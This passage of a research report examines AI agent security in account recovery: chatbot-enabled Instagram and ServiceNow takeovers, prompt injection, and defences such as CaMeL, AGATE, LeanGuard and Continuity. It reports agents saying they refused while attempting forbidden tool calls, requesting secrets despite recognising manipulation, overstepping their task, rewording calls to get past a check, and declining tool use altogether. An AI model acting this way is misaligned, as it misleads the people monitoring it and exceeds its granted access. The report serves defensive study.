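Even when told to verify authorisation, the agents refused in words but attempted the forbidden action anyway in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. The worst result came from GPT-5.2 when the instructions encouraged tool use. It attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in words (79.3%). The figure for Claude was 7.2%. A company that monitored only what GPT-5.2 wrote would have counted all 266 runs as refusals.

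Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because the tool calls come before the final answer. An agent may have retrieved the data, recognised the problem and then withheld the data from the user. That is a partial success if the tool only looks something up, but if the tool resets a password, the agent would be refusing after the reset had already happened.

Blocking forbidden calls reduced how often private data appeared in the agents' answers, by 6 to 31 percentage points under neutral instructions. It had no detectable effect on how often the agents attempted such calls, although the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about ten points. All six models now have successors, so the exact rates may be out of date.

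Suspicion also requires something suspicious to notice. Li, He and colleagues (2025) found in *STAC* that agents could do serious harm through a series of tool calls that each looked harmless.

### Can agents repair gaps in a procedure?

Flexibility can also help security, because people often use it to make up for bad rules. If someone had asked a support worker to send the password reset for the Obama White House account to an unfamiliar private mailbox, the worker would probably have asked some questions first, even if no rule required it. Flexible staff can also help owners whom a fixed script would lock out. If AI agents have similar judgement, replacing a script with an agent could make account recovery safer and more useful.

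There is some evidence for this. The simulated tools in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment had no access checks of their own and returned everything the agent asked for. Unless the separate program was blocking calls, only the agent's refusal to use the tools could prevent a leak. Claude refused to use them on 95% of improper requests when told to verify authorisation. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's browser tests, three agents ignored every planted instruction, although the browsers would have allowed the theft.

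But much of the caution in the first experiment came from agents not using tools at all. Under neutral instructions, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs in which an agent used at least one tool, only 11% to 24% were free of forbidden calls, depending on the model. A help desk that turns everyone away also prevents theft, but repairing the gap requires telling the owner from an impostor. Neither study measured whether agents can do this.

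Agents can also overstep when nobody is trying to trick them. They attempted a forbidden call in 3.8% of the legitimate requests. DeepSeek was asked only to check one logging setting. It found the answer, then requested the system's entire configuration. Meta reported in December 2025 that AI had helped more owners recover hacked accounts, but that doesn't show how well an agent deals with impostors.

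An agent's judgement can fail even after it has recognised the danger. In one run, Claude identified the request as an attempt at manipulation in its written reasoning and listed reasons not to comply. It then requested four passwords and keys for live systems, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle" whether the user had permission. The blocking program stopped the calls in that run. By a rough keyword count, 87% of Claude's failures followed this pattern of recognising a risk and proceeding anyway.

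An agent can reasonably rely on access controls if they exist and can judge the request. But the designers of those controls may have expected the agent to screen requests first, in which case nobody screens them.

### Was the AI agent the cause?

Meta blamed the Instagram takeovers on a bug outside the AI tool, and a web form with the same bug would have sent reset links to strangers too. A commenter on a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier similarly argued that the program sending the reset email should accept only addresses the owner had securely set earlier. On this view, the company forgot an ordinary check, and using a chatbot made little difference.

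Schneier (2026) disagrees in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*. He thinks Meta has probably blocked this trick but that many others remain, which "cannot be blocked as a class", because chatbots are "not trustworthy enough for this application". In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) also objects to the authority Meta gave the assistant, and advises companies not to let a support bot hand over an account in one step.

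One way to test these explanations is to imagine changing one thing about each system and ask whether the attack would still have worked. The table applies this test to Instagram and to ServiceNow, whose agents let an outsider create an administrator account.

| Change | Instagram | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the agent with a form or preset menu, but leave the faulty check | The takeover still works, if Meta's account is right | The outsider gets in but can do little |
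| Keep the agent and repair the check | The takeover fails, unless the agent can also add a new address | The outsider can't get in by this route |
| Keep the agent and the faulty check, but remove the agent's power over accounts | The assistant can't give an account away | The outsider can't create an administrator |

In the Instagram case, the facts mostly support the missing-check explanation. The attackers used a plain request, and the repair Meta promised is a comparison that any web form could make. Schneier's claim about classes of attack is too broad here, because a recovery program that sends links only to addresses already on file blocks every attempt to redirect a link, however the attacker words the request. His view is stronger if the reporters were right that the assistant could add a new address to an account.

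The agent may still have made the missing check easier to overlook. A web form that asked strangers where to send somebody else's password reset would look wrong to most reviewers, but in a support chat, an email address is one more thing a customer might type. This is only a guess, since Meta hasn't published its design reviews.

In the ServiceNow case, the faulty check and the agent's authority matter more equally. The faulty check could let someone in, and the agent's authority accounts for most of the damage they could then do.

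Neither case rules out using an AI agent for account recovery, because the agent can explain the procedure, collect information and start a reset while a fixed control decides where the reset link goes. Schneier's objection is hardest to answer when owners have lost access to their old mailbox and can't pass any fixed check. If the service lets an agent decide from the conversation alone whether to believe them, an impostor can tell the same story as many times as the service allows.

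## Which designs keep guarantees intact around an AI agent?

A fixed control that decides where a reset link goes needs facts that neither the requester nor the agent can alter, such as which addresses were already on file. Researchers have proposed several designs. The simplest only limit what one agent may do and don't pass such facts to the control. Others do, by labeling data with its origin, keeping a history of tool calls, or requiring signed evidence for every change to a request.

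### Limits on combined powers

In June 2025, Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, anyone whose text it reads may be able to trick it into leaking the data. Comet had all three in Brave's demonstration, since it could open Gmail, read a stranger's Reddit comment and post a reply. Removing any one of them would have stopped the theft.

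Meta published a similar rule that October, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under it, an agent should do at most two of the following in a single session: process untrusted input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

An account recovery assistant has trouble following the rule. It must read messages from strangers, because anyone can claim to be locked out, and it must also look up and change accounts. Meta's own Instagram assistant, launched less than five months after the rule, appears to have done all three. Meta promised replies in under five seconds, which would leave no time for a person to approve a reset.

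A company could comply by splitting the work between the agent and a separate program. The agent could only ask the program to start a reset for a named account. The program would never read the conversation and would send the link to an address already on file. The agent would then handle untrusted input and cause one kind of change, without seeing private data.

But if the agent could also tell the program where to send the link, it would have the same number of powers and the Instagram takeovers would still work. The rule helps identify dangerous agents, but the safety of the split depends on which facts the program accepts from the agent.

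### Labels that record where data came from

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and checks the label before a program uses the data. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which record who may receive the data, from integrity labels, which record how much the system trusts it. Private data must not reach people who lack permission to see it, and untrusted data must not control important actions.

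*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which gives an agent's whole working context one pair of labels. The pair combines the labels of everything the model has read so far. The Comet attack shows how this would work:

| Step | Who may receive the context | May the context trigger important actions? |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | Anyone | Yes |
| The agent reads the Reddit page | Anyone | No |
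| The agent reads a login code in Gmail | Only the user | No |

Posting the login code on Reddit would break both rules, because private data would reach the public and untrusted text could have triggered the post. A label check could therefore stop the theft even if the hidden comment completely fooled the model. It could also stop the agent earlier, when it requests the code.

The labels only become stricter as the agent reads more, so they also get in the way of legitimate tasks. For example, a user who asks the agent to read a web page and then email a colleague could run into the same restriction. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding some untrusted text from the main model and having an isolated model answer questions about it. The reported loss of usefulness is modest on AgentDojo, a common set of test tasks with planted attacks.

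CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the two roles completely. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model, which has no tools, processes emails, web pages and other untrusted data, so an instruction planted there can corrupt a summary but can't add a step to the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the operator's policies before each tool call.

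#### How CaMeL's guarantee fails between agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this guarantee survives when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. In the test system, one agent coordinated the task, one read a database and one sent messages. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

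The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan. This was a compositional failure in the strict sense, because each agent followed a plan based only on its user's instructions, but the messaging agent's "user" was another agent passing on a stranger's text.

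Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions about what plans agents can write, any such hierarchy of two or more agents loses the guarantee if just one tool returns untrusted data. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, uses separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the contents of the data channel.

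The researchers tested five models on 949 attacks each. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. With a separate CaMeL around each agent, 0.2% succeeded, all by crossing a boundary between agents in the way described. With multi-CaMeL, none succeeded. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that attacks tailored to it might do better.

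The protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, individual CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's allowed steps the agent takes. If a recovery plan included "if the old mailbox is lost, use the new address", an attacker could make the agent use the new address just by triggering that condition.

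Labels could have prevented the Instagram takeovers if a policy had required each reset link's destination to come from the account database. If the assistant could also add addresses to an account, the database would have to store each address's label. Otherwise, the system would trust the attacker's address when it read it from the database.

Tracking labels also takes time and money. *SPIDES* applies them to browser agents at an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, about twice the cost without them. *Flowsh* (2026) extends them to an agent's command line, where tasks took 25% to 34% longer. According to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), giving sensitive tools only to particular agents can reduce the loss of usefulness. Dividing work among more agents also keeps restrictive labels from spreading as far, but the number of connections to monitor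 can grow with the square of the number of agents, from as many as 45 pairs among 10 agents to 190 among 20.

#### AGATE

CaMeL has to run the agent's plan itself, whereas *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that developers can add to existing agent software at the point where it carries out tool calls. The check separately examines who authorised the action and where the data in it came from.

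In AGATE, an approval counts only if the operator configured it or the agent's host software recorded a real confirmation. The words "the user approved this" in a document have no effect. Each confirmation covers one exact set of parameters in one session, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. By default, a confirmation expires after 30 minutes or three uses. To trace data, AGATE stores fingerprints of text the agent has read and looks for the same text in outgoing tool calls.

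This matching can miss attacks. In one test, a forged note claimed that the user had approved permanent deletion of some emails. AGATE denied the agent's call because the call's contents matched an untrusted source. The agent then reworded the parameters, and a later call reached a simulated deletion tool. CaMeL's interpreter wouldn't depend on the wording, because it follows each value through the program.

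The matching also interferes with harmless work. AGATE issued eight denials across six of 11 ordinary file tasks, and five of them were for legitimate reuse of a file's contents. The researchers didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result. They also collected 153 attack sequences, but mainly to see how agents behave without AGATE, so the study gives no overall rate of attacks prevented.

### Rules about combinations and sequences

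Some rules concern the set of tools in a session. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft, give every tool a policy. It states the most sensitive data the tool handles, whether that data may leave the organisation, and which networks the tool may use. When a session starts, a program combines the policies by taking the strictest value on each point. If tool i handles data of sensitivity Cᵢ, the session's level is

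C = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ),

so adding a tool can tighten the restrictions but never relax them.

Checking tools' network permissions in pairs isn't enough. Suppose one tool may use networks A and B, a second may use B and C, and a third may use A and C. Every pair has a network in common, but no network is open to all three, so the program rejects the set.

A second check runs during the session. In one example, an agent reads public product information and then queries employee salaries, which must stay inside the organisation. The query succeeds, but the session is now permanently confidential. When the agent later tries to upload a file to an outside service, the program blocks the upload and ends the session.

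Schneider and colleagues tried every combination of 16 policies. The stricter version of their method rejected 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of groups of three, while the looser version rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of groups of three. The researchers ran no attacks, so these figures measure only how restrictive the method is for one catalogue of tools. In the stricter version, the email policy was incompatible with all 15 others. Even the looser version would stop a recovery assistant from reading confidential account records and sending a reset email in the same session, so a company would again have to give the two jobs to separate programs.

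*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested more specific rules, such as one against contacting the network after reading sensitive data. Its system judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, but so did a conventional scoring program and a language model given the same facts. This suggests that the information mattered more than the method of reasoning. Results were much worse without the rules about combinations.

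#### LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote rules that also depend on the order of events. The rules are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A rule can refer to the previous event, to something that happened at any earlier time, or to a condition that has held ever since some event. A tool call goes ahead only if

(some permission covers it) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check produced an error).

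The researchers proved that their program applies these rules exactly as mathematically defined. They sorted forbidden calls into five kinds, shown here with invented examples from account recovery.

| Kind of violation | Example |
|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | The agent calls a tool that doesn't exist or leaves out the account name |
| State incompatibility | The agent sends a reset link for a deleted account |
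| Temporal incompatibility | The agent sends the link before comparing the address with the one on file |
| Authorisation failure | The agent changes an account that doesn't belong to the requester |
| Policy prohibition | The agent turns off the second factor, which the company never allows in a chat |

The team tested five fairly small Qwen models on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when refusals identified the broken rule, a difference that could be chance. It fell to 68.9% when refusals gave no explanation, which is unlikely to be chance.

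On a benchmark of deliberate attacks, direct prompt injection succeeded in 57.9% of runs without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. The success rate of attacks hidden in outside content fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the rules in this test let agents read records but not change them. The phone company tasks are a better test because they rarely required changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

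LeanGuard can also search for a permitted version of a blocked call. Of 252 calls blocked because of a wrong value, it found a provably acceptable correction for 88. In 64 of those, the correction sent a refund to the customer's original payment method, much like sending a reset link to the address on file. The search ran after the tests, so the agents never received the corrections.

### Contracts between controls

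A company may already have a policy check, a label tracker and a final approval step, each from a different supplier. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) ask what these controls must pass to one another for the whole chain to be secure. They assume the AI agent is hostile and may propose any action.

They give each control an assume–guarantee contract with two extra parts. For control i, the contract is

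Cᵢ = (Aᵢ, Gᵢ, Pᵢ, Mᵢ).

The table explains the four parts, using a program that converts an approved payment into a bank's format.

| Part | Meaning | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Aᵢ, assumptions | What must be true of the input | The policy check has approved the payment |
| Gᵢ, guarantees | What the control then promises about its output | The payment names a definite bank account |
| Pᵢ, preserved fields | What the control may not change | The payer and the amount |
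| Mᵢ, permitted transformations | What it may change, and the test each change must pass | A merchant's short name may become an account number if a trusted directory confirms the match |

Suppose the policy check approves a payment to a merchant identified by an alias. A faulty conversion program then replaces the alias with an attacker's account number and signs the result. The valid signature proves only which program produced the request. A list of allowed tools doesn't block the request, because the action is still a payment. A final permit for this exact payment doesn't help either if the system issues it after the replacement, because it then authorizes payment to the attacker's account.

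In Continuity, the conversion program must also present a statement signed by the directory. The statement names the alias, the account it stands for, the task and an expiry date. A separate verifier checks that the alias matches the approved request and that the account matches the final request. The faulty program can't forge the directory's signature, so the payment stops.

A trusted authority signs the original permission, and later steps can narrow it but not widen it. If a value, such as the amount on an invoice, comes from an untrusted document, a trusted validator must approve that exact value for that exact field. The verifier then issues a single-use permit. Just before acting, the final program checks that nobody has withdrawn the permission or changed the policy. Zheng and Yang prove that if all these conditions hold and no action can bypass the final check, every protected effect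 has a complete chain of valid evidence behind it.

For Instagram, the account database would have to sign a statement that the destination address was on file before the session.

#### The 32 fault classes

Zheng and Yang tested their program against 32 kinds of fault, which fall into eight groups.

| Group | Fault classes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original permission | 4 | An unauthorised program starts the chain |
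| Data origin and release | 7 | A step drops the record of where a value came from |
| Identity and order of steps | 3 | One program signs in another's place |
| Authority and policy | 5 | A step gives itself wider powers |
| Contents of the action | 4 | The destination changes |
| Transformations | 3 | The directory's statement is missing |
| State at the final check | 3 | Someone has withdrawn the permission |
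| Repeats and other routes | 3 | An attacker reuses an old permit |

The evaluation tested 32 faults in four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), with 20 variants of each fault in each setting, for a total of 2,560 attacks. It compared Continuity with six less complete sets of controls.

| Controls | Attacks that caused harm | Combinations of fault and setting stopped, of 128 |
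|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| List of allowed tools | 100% | 0 |
| Policy check | 96.9% | 4 |
| Policy check with data origin | 84.4% | 20 |
| Permit for the final action | 81.3% | 24 |
| Policy check and final permit | 65.6% | 44 |
| Continuity | 0% | 128 |

The strongest incomplete set checks the request near the start and the action at the end but doesn't verify how the request led to the action. Continuity completed all 700 legitimate tasks and asked for help with all 200 that lacked the necessary evidence. The checks took a median of 7 milliseconds, excluding network and model time.

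These tests check conformance against the paper's own list of faults and don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. The 20 variants differ in details such as names and amounts, so the percentages depend on the 128 combinations. The 65.6% is 84 ÷ 128, and a different list would give a different figure. The tests used no language model, and the six weaker sets are simplified examples, not commercial products. The results are better evidence that the program does what its design requires and that a gap between two sound checks can let many kinds of fault through.

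Zheng and Yang also removed one protection at a time and counted how many of the 128 combinations caused harm again. The count was 24 without the record of data origin, 24 without the contract checks, and 24 when an action could avoid the final check. It was 16 without the checks on the original permission and eight without the checks on directory statements. It was zero without the rule against wider powers, because other checks caught the same faults.

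### A policy check behind a compromised reviewer

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller design with a real language model. The pipeline had a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that reviewed each action and an executor that carried it out. Before acting, the executor required a signed approval and separately checked the action against a written policy. The test set contained 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones.

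In one attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that forged approvals. Every unsafe action went ahead without the executor's two checks. Using both checks blocked all of them, although the attack still bypassed the validator's review every time.

The two checks were then tested separately against an attacker who had the secret key for signing approvals. The policy check stopped every unsafe action, while the signature check stopped none because the attacker could sign anything. A signature can still keep out attackers who don't have the key, but it shows where an approval came from, not whether the action is allowed.

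The perfect score calls for some caution because the first policy copied the labels that the researchers used to score the test, so it was bound to block the right tasks. A policy written without those labels got the same result, but the same team wrote both. In a different attack, a retrieved document contained a forged approval. This made the validator too strict, and it blocked 49% of safe tasks. Adding a model that removed such claims before the review reduced this to 7%.

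### Do these defences add up?

In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that designers keep adding defences without defining what a secure agent is. They propose *intent-to-execution integrity*, which means that an agent's actions faithfully reflect its user's intent. It requires four properties at once.

| Property | What it requires | What current techniques can do |
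|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action comes from an authenticated user's instructions | Strong enforcement, as in CaMeL and FIDES, but with limits on what the agent can do |
| Data flow integrity | Data goes only where it is allowed to go | Strong enforcement, but someone must write a policy for each tool |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant or manipulative text doesn't affect the agent's decisions | No guarantee |
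| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what it declares | Partial protection from code inspection and restricted permissions |

For judgment integrity, let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on a request q after reading data d. Adding irrelevant text δ to the data should make no difference:

J(q, d with δ added) = J(q, d).

A recovery agent would violate this if it believed an impostor because of a moving story that proved nothing about who owned the account.

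None of the 11 defences Qu and colleagues reviewed fully provides all four properties. Designs such as CaMeL control which tool the agent calls but assume the tool isn't malicious. Others confine malicious tools but don't ensure that the agent calls them for the right reason. Attackers have already planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in the public collection for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

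Qu and colleagues conclude that existing protections don't combine into a complete one. They analysed the designs but didn't test them together. The later CaMeL experiment supports their conclusion and goes further, because even instruction integrity, for which they had given CaMeL the top rating, failed as soon as one CaMeL agent passed work to another.

Continuity, published four months after that paper, answers part of its criticism by specifying how different controls should connect. But it doesn't protect the agent's judgment, and it can't verify that a trusted source is correct. In account recovery, the agent's judgment matters less if a fixed control determines where the link is sent. The same approach wouldn't work for an agent that reviews research papers, because its job is to judge them.

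### What every design still depends on

All these designs rely on trusted components. LeanGuard's proof assumes that the program connecting it to the company's database reports the facts correctly. Continuity relies on the authorities that issue permissions, the directories that confirm matches, and its own verifier. Trusting such programs is still better than trusting a language model, because engineers can inspect and test them more thoroughly. Continuity's security core, for example, is about 1,500 lines of code. Zheng and Yang's proof covers the design, but nobody has proved that the code follows it.

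The checks also have to cover every route to an effect, a requirement called *complete mediation*. ServiceNow's chatbot interface, which bypassed the second factor, was an unprotected route. Zhang and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same problem while testing AGATE. After they restricted one way of running commands, the number of attack sequences that reached their goal by reading data rose from three to eight. They caution that the two counts may not cover the same attacks. An STPA-style diagram can help a company find unprotected routes, but adding a tool later can open another.

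A policy can be wrong even when it is enforced correctly. A language model drafted LeanGuard's customer-service rules, and people corrected them by hand. Two of the rules were still stricter than the companies' simulated policies required, and they alone accounted for 164 blocked calls. A rule that is too loose is harder to notice because it causes no complaints. The proofs can't detect either mistake, since they show only that the program follows its rules.

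When a rule blocks legitimate work, the usual fallback is to ask a person. *Flowsh* warns that blocking without an approval process can stop harmless tasks. But users who see many requests may start approving them by habit. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 2,000 is an attack. The user would see an attack about once every 100 days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless requests. *APPA* (2026) describes a design that reduces the need for approvals. After a blocked step, it automatically searches for a permitted way to continue.

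The tests described here provide little evidence of how carefully people would read such requests. In LeanGuard's customer-service tests, a language model acted as the confirmation screen, and Continuity's tests counted a task as handled correctly once the program had asked for help. AGATE and LeanGuard both tie an approval to the exact action, which prevents an attacker from reusing it for something else, but a person could still approve a request without reading it.

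In account recovery, even a careful approval gives no protection if it comes from the person asking for the reset. The ServiceNow intruder showed this when he approved his own agent's actions. The service has to ask the owner through a phone or mailbox registered before the request.
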